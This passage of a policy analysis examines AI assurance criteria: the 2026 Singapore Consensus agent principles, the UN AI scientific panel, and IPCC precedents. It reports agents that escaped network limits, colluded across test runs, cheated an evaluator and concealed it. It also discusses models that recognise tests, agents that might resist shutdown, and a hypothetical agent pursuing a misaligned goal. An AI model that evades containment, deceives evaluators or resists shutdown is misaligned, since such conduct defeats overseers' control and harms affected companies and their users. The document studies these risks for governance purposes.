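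Singapore's government seems to think that common standards are still needed, even with the Consensus. Two months after the second edition appeared, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said that countries needed common rules and testing standards for AI, and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

### What current tests cannot do

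The 2026 edition is more definite about the limits of tests than about thresholds. It says that testers cannot yet establish that a model lacks a particular harmful ability or would never behave in a particular harmful way. It also says that established methods cannot provide high-confidence estimates of, or assurances about, a model's worst-case risks. Both statements bear directly on a developer's claim that a system is safe.

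The first statement applies when a regulator asks about a particular danger, such as whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The second applies when the regulator asks how bad a model's behaviour could get, because testers can find a lower bound on the worst case but have no reliable way to calculate an upper bound.

Researchers have tried to make the lower bound more informative. Some test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the safeguards that make it refuse requests. Others give the model tools or make small changes to its internal workings. These methods reveal behaviour that ordinary tests would miss, but they can't show that nothing worse remains.

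These statements carry some weight because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI contributed to the document. Their employers use such tests to decide whether to release models, so they had little commercial reason to play down the tests' reliability. Researchers who want more funding for better tests, however, have an interest in stressing how poor the current ones are. The statements are also consistent with the evaluation gap described in the International AI Safety Report, though the two documents share too many contributors for one to independently confirm the other. Agreement on these limits might still help a regulator who had no threshold, for example by providing grounds to question a safety claim based only on clean test results.

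Evaluation awareness gives a regulator another reason to doubt clean results. Casper and Mindermann cite an outside evaluation of Claude 4.6 that Apollo Research found uninformative about alignment. They conclude that evaluation awareness has already undermined some test procedures, but they are less sure whether future models will be able to recognise well-designed tests. As possible solutions, they suggest removing the cues that reveal a test, making tests harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour during the test, and designing controls that would be difficult for future systems to evade.

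Apollo noticed the problem because the model mentioned it. An evaluator who only counted such remarks would underestimate the problem, because Claude Opus 4.6 recognised far more of the UK AI Security Institute's tests than it mentioned.

### What a year changed

The sentence about ruling out harmful capabilities appears word for word in both editions, but the evidence given with it changed. In 2025, Song and colleagues worried that testers might overlook something, and gave the example of a system that provided instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

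Developers had often been able to argue that a model was not capable enough to be dangerous. By 2026, test results had made this much harder to argue for the most advanced models. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. They add that some developers could no longer use their own evaluations to rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities.

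This may be why the two editions ask for different research on dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Song and colleagues wanted better ways to draw out a model's harmful abilities and to detect rare or suppressed ones. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann repeated both requests and added practical thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities pose an unacceptable risk in a particular use. Developers have little need for an exact threshold until they can no longer be sure that every model is below it. Casper and Mindermann also judged that better tests of dangerous capabilities might be critical within several months.

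## The 2026 principles for managing AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little human supervision. A shop might use one to read a customer's complaint, look up the order and issue a refund. A faulty agent can do more harm than a faulty chatbot, because it acts directly on other systems and people have fewer chances to intervene. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore sets out ten principles for companies that build and use agents. These principles are the closest an AI consensus process has come to producing assurance criteria.

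Casper and Mindermann began with hazards already identified by Chinese standards researchers, several national cybersecurity agencies, academics and others. They matched each hazard to a principle and gave examples of safeguards, but did not claim that the list was complete.

| Principle | Hazard | Example of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gains or uses abilities its task does not require | Permissions that cover only the current task |
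| Traceable identity | Nobody can tell which agent acted, or on whose authority | A unique identifier for each agent |
| Auditability | Nobody can investigate the agent's actions, because there is no record of them | Logs that reveal tampering |
| Validated deployment | A company deploys an agent without knowing its limits or how it fails | Tests before release, then a gradual rollout |
| Adversarial resilience | Attackers exploit the agent, its tools or its suppliers in ways that ordinary tests miss | Red-teaming designed for agents |
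| Multi-agent stability | Errors spread and grow as agents interact | Safety controls for the whole group of agents |
| Runtime assurance | The agent's behaviour drifts after approval and nobody notices | Continuous checks against expected behaviour |
| Interruptibility | Nobody can stop or reverse a harmful action | Stop controls that the agent cannot alter |
| Legibility | People cannot understand why the agent acted as it did | Explanations of the agent's plans and choice of tools |
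| Human oversight | The agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions without meaningful review | A person's approval before such actions |

The companion report also divides the work among the companies involved. For interruptibility, the agent's developer builds the stop control, and the company that deploys the agent decides what should trigger it. A regulator could use this division to decide which company to ask for evidence, since no single company controls everything an agent depends on.

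### Convergence as evidence

Casper and Mindermann support each principle with two kinds of source. Laws, standards and official guidance show what governments require or recommend, while research papers and companies' technical documents show how developers put the principle into practice. Where several sources have independently recommended or adopted the same thing, the companion report treats this as a sign of convergence.

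Least privilege is among the best-supported principles. Official bodies in Singapore and China recommend it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all run agents in isolated environments that limit what the agents can reach. These companies compete and work under different governments, so the fact that they all do this is good evidence that it is feasible. OpenAI's coding agent, for example, has network access switched off by default, so a competitor would find it hard to persuade a regulator that such a restriction was impossible.

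It is harder to infer that a common practice is effective. OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and LangChain, which makes software for building agents, all let a person approve an agent's action before it happens. But Anthropic and Perplexity have warned of approval fatigue, in which users become so used to confirmation prompts that they approve actions without checking them. Anthropic's data on real use are more encouraging, and suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. A regulator who required approval prompts because most developers offer them could not assume that users would check actions before approving them.

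Casper and Mindermann report these problems themselves, and conclude that oversight should depend on the stakes and length of the task. One of their priorities for future research is finding out where risk-management practices "hold up under real use". The companion report is largely a synthesis by Bommasani's definitions, but much of the evidence it synthesises is about what organisations do or recommend. Studies comparing harm with and without a safeguard would be better evidence of whether it works. The method could also overlook an effective safeguard that only one developer has tried.

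### Whether the sources are independent

Agreement among ten sources is less impressive if several of them got the idea from the same place. The companion report's use of Singapore's own guidance illustrates the problem. IMDA, which helped to organise the Consensus, developed the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for companies that use agents. The framework gives an overview of risks and of "emerging best practices" in managing them. The government launched it in January 2026 (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, press release, 2026) and added case studies of how organisations could apply it in May (AI Verify Foundation, *Resource Library*).

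Two months later, the companion report cited the framework, or a case study based on it, to support six of the ten principles. Two of the document's seven writing coordinators worked for IMDA. Company practice had therefore helped shape official guidance, which the writers then cited alongside company practice as a sign of convergence. A regulator in another country who adopted the principles might think that governments and industry had reached the same answer independently.

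Another two of the coordinators came from Concordia AI. Under traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, the companion report cites a risk-management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. Some of the American evidence also has a common origin. The companion report cites answers from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity to the same US government consultation on agent security. Companies that answer the same questions are likely to discuss the same topics, even if they write their answers separately.

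These sources are worth using because people who write guidance on agents are likely to know the subject well, and official guidance that ignored companies' experience would probably be worse. But counting the sources exaggerates how much support a principle has. Casper and Mindermann set no minimum number of sources for convergence and no test of whether the sources are independent. A regulator would have to trace each recommendation to its origin before deciding how much weight to give the overlap.

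### Least privilege as a criterion

Least privilege comes close to having all four parts of a criterion. The property is that an agent's capabilities should be "the minimum necessary for its current task and context", and should change as the task does. The shop's refund agent needs to see one customer's order and refund the price, but it doesn't need other customers' records or the power to change a supplier's bank details.

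An inspector can measure this by listing the agent's permissions and comparing them with what the task requires. The inspector can also have the agent attempt something outside its permissions, to confirm that the system blocks it. These checks avoid much of the problem of evaluation awareness, because recognising a test does not change which files an agent has permission to open. The agent must be unable to alter the controls, or it could do so after the inspection.

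An inspector also has to assess permissions together. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's explanation that its coding agent needs limits on both file and network access, because a compromised agent could use whichever was unrestricted to escape the limit on the other. Because permissions are supposed to change during a task, the inspector needs records of what the agent could do at each stage as well as its settings on the day of the visit.

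The threshold is zero unnecessary permissions, so no one has to choose a number, but someone still has to decide which permissions are necessary. The shop can justify access to every customer's record if it describes the task as "customer service", but not if it describes it as "refund this order". A regulator would need a rule on how narrowly companies must define tasks. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology avoids the question for one kind of permission by recommending that agents never have administrator privileges, which usually give control over a whole computer.

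The companion report has part of a decision rule. An agent that needs more access must get explicit authorisation, and some actions should be impossible for it. The rule covers what the agent may do next, but not what happens to a company that has given its agent too much access. A regulator could add this fairly easily, for example by requiring the company to suspend the agent and remove the extra permissions before restarting it.

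With those additions, least privilege would be a usable but narrow criterion. Meeting it would limit the damage an agent could do, but would not show that the agent performs as intended, because an agent with exactly the right permissions can still refund the wrong amount.

### Validated deployment as a criterion

The principle of validated deployment is more relevant to a regulator deciding whether to approve a release. Casper and Mindermann say that the criteria for testing and releasing an agent should reflect how independently it acts, how sensitive its field is and how much it can do. The principle therefore requires companies to have release criteria but does not supply them.

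The companion report describes several measurement methods. Amazon Web Services proposes assessing an agent's quality, performance, responsibility and cost, with people checking each. Anthropic suggests grading by fixed rules where possible, by a language model where necessary and by people where the results need further checks. Its testing tool, Petri, uses one AI agent to place another in realistic situations. Language models then score the records and pass the most worrying cases to people. Anthropic and OpenAI used Petri in a joint exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in its own tests.

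Petri is a promising step towards shared measurement, but evaluators who use it can still choose different situations and score different behaviour. The companion report does not specify a standard set of tests or how accurate a test must be before a company can rely on it.

What a test measures also affects whether an agent passes. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic tasks without leaking sensitive data, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*. Some agents completed the task but mishandled the data, so a test that scored only the finished work would have passed them. According to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*, IMDA's framework recommends testing whether an agent carries out the task accurately, follows policy, uses its tools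 correctly and copes with errors. A regulator would need a threshold for each of these, or a rule for combining them.

The companion report gives no threshold value for validated deployment and leaves the deploying company to set criteria suited to its own use of the agent. It lists "risk-gated deployment thresholds" as an example of good practice, and cites a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) under which organisations should review risk and capability thresholds before deciding whether to deploy. If an agent leaked data in one of every 200 test tasks, one company might accept that rate while another insisted on one in 10,000, and both could claim to have followed the principle.

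There is a good case for letting the threshold vary, since an agent that moves money needs a lower error rate than one that suggests restaurants. Chinese guidance classifies systems by how critical their use is, how capable they are and how widely people use them. A regulator could adopt this structure and set a maximum error rate for each class. A public authority would then choose the rates, rather than the company that wants to use the agent.

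The decision rule is more developed. Companies can release an agent in stages and decide in advance when to expand or restrict its autonomy. Amazon Web Services describes systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security event. Casper and Mindermann also want companies to reassess agents during use, and they want outside evaluators to verify that agents meet the deployment criteria. A regulator could require all of this now and make companies write down their criteria before testing. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had followed its own rules, though not whether the rules were strict enough.

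None of the other eight principles has a numerical threshold either, but some need one less than others. An inspector can check without one whether a log records an agent's actions, or whether each agent has its own identifier. Adversarial resilience, like validated deployment, has more need of a threshold, because no test can rule out every possible attack and someone has to decide how much resistance is enough.

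### What the principles leave out

Casper and Mindermann describe the findings as "exploratory" and not a definitive framework. They found less agreement about agents than about more established AI risks. Principles based on established security engineering, such as least privilege, are easier to apply because compatible tools already exist. How to manage many agents at once, and the outside tools they use, is still being researched. The Cooperative AI Foundation's separate memo *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* draws on a 2026 workshop about how to govern groups of agents, which suggests that thresholds for them are still at an early stage.

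The most important omission for alignment is in the companion report's conclusion. The safeguards address agents that are "compromised, misused, or malfunctioning", but not agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while "functioning exactly as engineered".

Suppose the shop trains its refund agent to reduce complaints, and the agent learns to discourage customers from complaining. No attacker has taken it over, no user has misused it, and its software works as designed. It has its own identifier and only the permissions it needs, and its log contains every message. The stop control works, but nobody sees a reason to use it. An inspector who checked these features would find nothing wrong, although the agent's goal is not the one the shop intended.

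Runtime assurance might not catch the problem either, because it compares an agent's behaviour with the behaviour the company approved. If the agent was already discouraging complaints during its tests, there would be no drift to detect. Legibility and human oversight could help if someone read the messages and recognised the pattern, but a person who approves only refunds would never see the customers who had given up. The agent's own explanations might not help, because they may be inaccurate. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic research that found a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

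A company that followed all ten principles could therefore make a good case that it can limit, trace and stop its agent. It would still need separate evidence that the agent's behaviour and goals match what people intended.

The principles are still useful against a misaligned agent, because limits on its permissions reduce the harm it can do whatever its goals are. In its discussion of interruptibility, the companion report also acknowledges that a sufficiently capable agent might resist shutdown to preserve its goals. This makes the controls harder to test. If an agent stops when told to in a test, that is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do if it were trying to keep running.

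Three US government bodies, NIST, NSA and CISA, have since addressed part of this gap in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). This is voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's policies or controls, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. An observer can identify such an incident without knowing the agent's goals. The guidance also includes a partial decision rule that the organisation should verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. An agent that pursued the wrong goal without breaching any limit, like the one in the shop, might never cause such an incident.

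Casper and Mindermann list other gaps. An agent that satisfies every principle could still contribute to harm that spreads through society to people not involved in its operation. Self-improving agents would need risk assessments that keep up with their changing properties. The principles also do not cover how to retire an agent, including revoking its credentials and preserving the records of what it did.

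### Use since July 2026

There is no clear sign that any regulator or standards project had adopted the ten principles by early December 2026, or that any procurement rule included them. Five months is a short time for a government to change its rules, and officials may have used the companion report without citing it. Singapore is a good place to look for early use because its government organised the Consensus and was already writing guidance on agents.

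In August, a member of parliament asked whether Singapore would make requirements mandatory for high-consequence uses of agents. MDDI (2026) referred to the January framework and to an earlier answer about high-risk AI, but did not mention the principles. In October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026) and reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). That review could lead to the principles being included in official guidance. Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, has said that the January framework is "not a complete solution" and has to keep changing (*Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*).

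Some of Singapore's projects closely match the principles of traceable identity and auditability. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the country's financial regulator is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and to keep records for auditors. IMDA is working with internet companies on ways to identify agents across platforms. A government technology agency is building a register of the agents that public bodies use and the officials responsible for them. The match does not show that the companion report influenced these projects, which could equally have come from the earlier framework or from the same practical needs that led others to similar ideas.

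The principles could also reach regulators through technical standards. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore Champions New Global AI Testing Standardisation Efforts*, Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI that builds on IMDA's earlier testing guidance. The proposal predates the companion report, but it shows how national guidance can become the basis for an international standard. In November, the US agency NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, intended to inform later standards, and invited comments until 18 December. Shared definitions of attacks would help a regulator specify what adversarial resilience means, but the regulator would still need to choose tests and decide what counts as a pass.

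## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate from the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus instead rely on host governments, Britain and Singapore respectively. The panel's mandate should make its findings easier for regulators around the world to cite, but it also limits what the panel can tell them.

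### The mandate and the vote on members

Governments agreed to create the panel in September 2024, as part of a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also known as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. UN employees cannot join, and no more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The current members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

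The panel's main task is to synthesise and analyse existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. It can also issue thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. Under the resolution, these briefs form part of the annual reporting, so they may not prescribe policy either. The panel may not deal with military uses of AI.

The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups at which the panel presents its report. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The chairs of each Dialogue write a summary, and the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will also seek "common understandings" among governments about priorities for international governance. Neither the summaries nor the common understandings would bind an AI company, so the panel's findings become rules only if a government or regulator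 adopts them.

The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Euronews describes the American opposition as strong. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, while China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. The second International AI Safety Report came out the same month without American backing, so the US government now supports neither assessment. The panel still has American expertise, since Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer of the United States are members as individuals.

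### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts on 1 July (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The assessment covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and discusses assurance mainly in its passages on measurement and governance.

The panel finds that "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies design most of the methods for testing their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some developers now restrict models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and no outsider verifies the result. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised assessment by independent bodies.

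The panel cites only the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the sentence about goodwill. It cites the same report for the evidence dilemma and for its finding that AI governance is fragmented. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. A regulator should therefore treat each of these as one finding that appears in two documents, even though the second has the UN's name on it.

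The panel says that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its tools, its environment and its users. A model that behaves well in a laboratory might behave badly once a shop connects it to customer records and a payment system. If the panel is right, a regulator could not assume that one approval of a model covered every use. It would have to assess each important use separately, or state the tools and conditions under which the approval held.

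The preliminary report also finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement, with clear expectations about when a person must intervene, whether an action can be reversed and who is accountable. Adding a human reviewer at every step does not automatically improve outcomes. The panel suggests assigning people to tasks that involve high uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that software cannot yet check. Until someone defines the requirement more precisely, a law that simply demands "human oversight" specifies a property without a way to measure it.

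To improve measurement, the panel points to tests in which a system does real work, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. However, realistic tests cost more to build than quizzes, and outsiders cannot examine a closed model's internals unless the company lets them. Developers also have no common standard for analysing how people use released systems without compromising privacy.

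Although the panel may not prescribe policy, it comes close in places. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. Both statements favour more regulation, but neither specifies what a company would have to prove.

The report ends with examples of subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

| Subject | What remains uncertain |
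|---|---|
| Productivity | Whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies |
| Jobs | What shape the effects on the labour market will take |
| Chemical and biological misuse | How large the risk from non-state actors is, and what could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
| Environment | The full costs of AI, which nobody measures and reports in a standard way |
| Supply chain | The full effects, from mining raw materials to disposing of hardware |
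| Governance | Whether existing rules and commitments work in practice |
| People and society | How individual use of AI affects society over time |

The entry on misuse contrasts with the Singapore Consensus, whose second edition also appeared in July 2026. In that edition, Casper and Mindermann warned that a major AI-enabled biological attack might be possible within months or years. The panel agrees that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but considers the extent of the risk poorly understood. These views are compatible, because an attack can be possible without anyone knowing how likely it is. A regulator deciding how much help a model may give to novices would want to know that likelihood.

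In its entry on governance, the panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, ranging from binding laws to voluntary commitments, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Even if the General Assembly lifted the ban on recommendations, the panel would have little evidence about which instruments to recommend.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The panel issued its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, less than three months after the preliminary report. The brief concerned an incident that began inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and spread to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

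Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says the agents got past network restrictions and communicated between test runs that were meant to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without anyone directing the individual steps. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible.

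Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, Scientific American reported. The company found no evidence of changes to its public models but was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data.

The incident happened during training and testing, before any release, which supports Casper and Mindermann's argument for outside oversight of the models that developers use internally.

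### What the panel concluded, and what it would not conclude

The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the independent AI model evaluator METR, and wider research. It described the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. It found that greater capability can help such agents find loopholes and hide what they do.

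Bengio put the case more simply in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control could occur when an AI system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it to do so. In Bengio's view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

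The panel offers two compatible explanations. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The other, which the panel considers graver, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they have done. These explanations call for different remedies. A company can fix weak network restrictions, and an inspector can check the fix. But if training produced the agent's goal, better restrictions would contain the agent only until it was capable enough to get around them.

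The panel did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It did not treat this uncertainty as reassuring, because stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider, but made no recommendations.

In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu called more directly for "system-level assurance" of the AI and its surroundings together, which would require new safeguards as well as changes to existing ones. This follows from the preliminary report's point about testing deployed systems, and the incident shows why assurance should cover both the AI and its surroundings. Testing the agents alone might have revealed a tendency to cheat, but not whether the network restrictions would hold. An inspection of only the restrictions might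 have missed that tendency, and therefore the reason to strengthen them. Lu did not say how much evidence about the AI and its surroundings would be enough, or whether strong containment could make up for doubts about an agent's goals.

### Whether a fast brief suits a regulator better

After an incident like this, a regulator has to decide whether similar work can continue and what to ask of the company. An annual survey of seven domains does little to help with those decisions. The brief, by contrast, appeared two months after OpenAI's confirmation and covered one set of failures in one kind of system.

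It also filled a gap left by the law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations were voluntary and limited, and GovAI finds that they left important questions unanswered. The panel could compare their results with wider research, but the resolution gives it no power to demand documents or interview staff. Much of its evidence therefore came from the two companies involved, and OpenAI in particular had an interest in protecting its reputation.

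The brief had less time for review than an annual report normally would. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updated versions at the same address. This is a sensible way to publish quickly, but a regulator relying on the first version would have to record which version it used and check whether later versions changed the relevant finding. The panel also wrote its preliminary report in a hurry, so the difference in review is smaller than it might seem.

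A larger limitation is that one incident cannot show how often something happens. Researchers needed records of many crashes to link blood alcohol to deaths. The brief shows that agents can cross the boundaries of a test, but not how many do or how the rate changes with their abilities. A regulator would need that information to set a threshold.

The brief is therefore more useful to a regulator than the survey, but mainly for decisions that are easy to reverse. It gives good grounds for asking other developers whether their test runs can communicate, or for inspecting their containment before they resume similar work. It is a much weaker basis for permanently limiting agents' capabilities.

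### Critics and replies

Researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab questioned the panel's independence a week after the preliminary report appeared. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel's value comes from its independence, and that the report leaves unresolved how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates it.

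The panel has since given part of an answer, saying that the UN secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Members must also disclose their interests, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Outsiders may therefore know that this safeguard exists without being able to check whether it works, and the panel makes much the same complaint about AI developers.

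It is also hard to tell how the members handle disagreement. The preliminary report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Its disclaimer says members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). This acknowledges dissent but does not identify the disputed findings. Resolution 79/325, unlike the procedures for the International AI Safety Report, has no rule for recording a minority view.

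Other critics think the panel obscures the responsibility of the people who build AI. Salvaggio (2026) makes this criticism of the preliminary report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, but calls sensible the report's statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. The report's definition of AI can contribute to the problem because it describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the companies that decide what the machines learn and where they act.

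The thematic brief drew a similar objection. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that OpenAI's system did what its makers had built it to do. They say the makers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few norms, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They also object to phrases such as "willingly took the risk", because they regard an agent's written reasoning as only plausible text that does not reveal intentions.

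The panel anticipates some of this criticism in its brief. In the passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, it describes words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. The critics reply that the panel does not use such words this way throughout the brief, and the phrase about willingly taking a risk suggests that they have a point. A regulator can avoid much of the dispute by defining violations in terms of actions. For example, system records can show whether an agent crossed a network boundary without permission, so the regulator does not need to establish what the agent wanted.

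Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability. The panel also discusses liability, but warns that it raises hard questions about causation, losses too large for one company to pay, and what counts as reasonable care. Liability would still require criteria, because a court deciding whether a developer had tested its agents carefully enough would need a standard to judge by. Judges would have to develop that standard themselves, usually after the harm had occurred.

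Some critics fear that the panel is too close to power, but the Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, worries that it has too little. The foundation calls the preliminary report "toothless" and blames a mandate to assess risk without any authority. But a panel with authority would probably meet more political resistance, and this one is already vulnerable to political pressure. The General Assembly appoints the panel's members and can decide whether to continue its mandate during a review of the Global Digital Compact, in the session that begins in September 2027. The secretariat is limited to existing UN resources and voluntary contributions.

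Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel could give governments a shared body of evidence if it can balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was more confident. When the preliminary report came out, he said in a United Nations release that the realities it described were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". That overstates what the panel did, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and the panel itself reported that much of the evidence about AI safety comes from developers whose tests outsiders cannot check.

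### The parts of a criterion supplied so far

The panel has made the most progress on defining the property to be assessed. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and it says evaluators should judge the whole deployed system. A regulator could start from this definition but would have to decide what "reliably" means. An agent that ignores one stop command in a million might be acceptable for booking restaurants but not for running a power grid.

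The panel has described what good tests would have to cover but has not provided one. Its account of the incident includes specific behaviors that would be useful for inspectors to check for, such as communication between separate test runs and attempts to deceive an evaluator. The absence of both would not show that an agent is safe.

The panel has not supplied a threshold for loss of control. Its brief gives no probability that a regulator could compare with a tolerable level of risk, and the ban on prescribing policy would stop the panel from choosing that level. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the regulation of AI, starting with the definition of harms and acceptable risks. The list also includes independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop dangerous activity. The panel's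 work could help with verification, but Parliament would have to define the acceptable risk and create the power.

The panel offers several options for the decision rule, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, which all have a record in other industries. It does not specify which result should trigger which response. One of the briefs it plans to write would examine AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, and regulators could learn from it which responses have worked. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page says that the next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

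## What the climate panel gave regulators and what it left to governments

The UN requires its AI panel to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which closely resembles how the older Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes its work. *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, quotes that description as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". Even so, countries reporting their greenhouse gas emissions under the Paris Agreement must now use methods that the IPCC wrote.

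The IPCC was not always meant to be neutral. Its original mandate in 1988 included recommending responses to climate change and suggesting elements of a possible treaty, as Hughes explains in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. After the first IPCC report in 1990, the UN General Assembly gave the policy work to a separate negotiating committee, which drafted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments still negotiate.

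### From nomination to approval

The IPCC had 195 member governments in 2025. It assesses published research in cycles of five to eight years and does no research of its own. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sixth cycle, which ran from 2015 to 2023, involved more than 700 authors and thousands of reviewers and produced about 8,000 pages.

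Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments first agree on a report's outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected bureau of experts selects them, aiming for a range of views and regions. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second, usually for at least as long. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so a regulator can check whether anyone disputed a finding and how the authors answered.

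Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the chapters behind it, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line. The principles of the IPCC (2013) require governments to seek consensus on a report. If they cannot reach it, the panel must explain the differing views and record them on request.

Line-by-line approval gives governments considerable influence over the summary. Hughes notes that governments have negotiated the rewording and removal of sections. Some have also tried to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of IPCC reports, according to *Governmental Approval*, another scholarly chapter. The procedures limit this influence by requiring the summary to be consistent with the chapters, and the lead authors should be consulted to make sure it is. But a summary can leave out or soften an awkward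 finding without contradicting the chapters.

In return, governments find the result hard to reject later. Buck and colleagues observe that climate negotiators do not usually question the official view once governments have approved it. A regulator can cite a sentence that its own government agreed to, but it cannot do this with the International AI Safety Report.

The process is also slow, and governments can delay it further. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that at a meeting in October 2025, governments again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear. Many wanted the main reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to review the drafts.

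### Words for uncertainty

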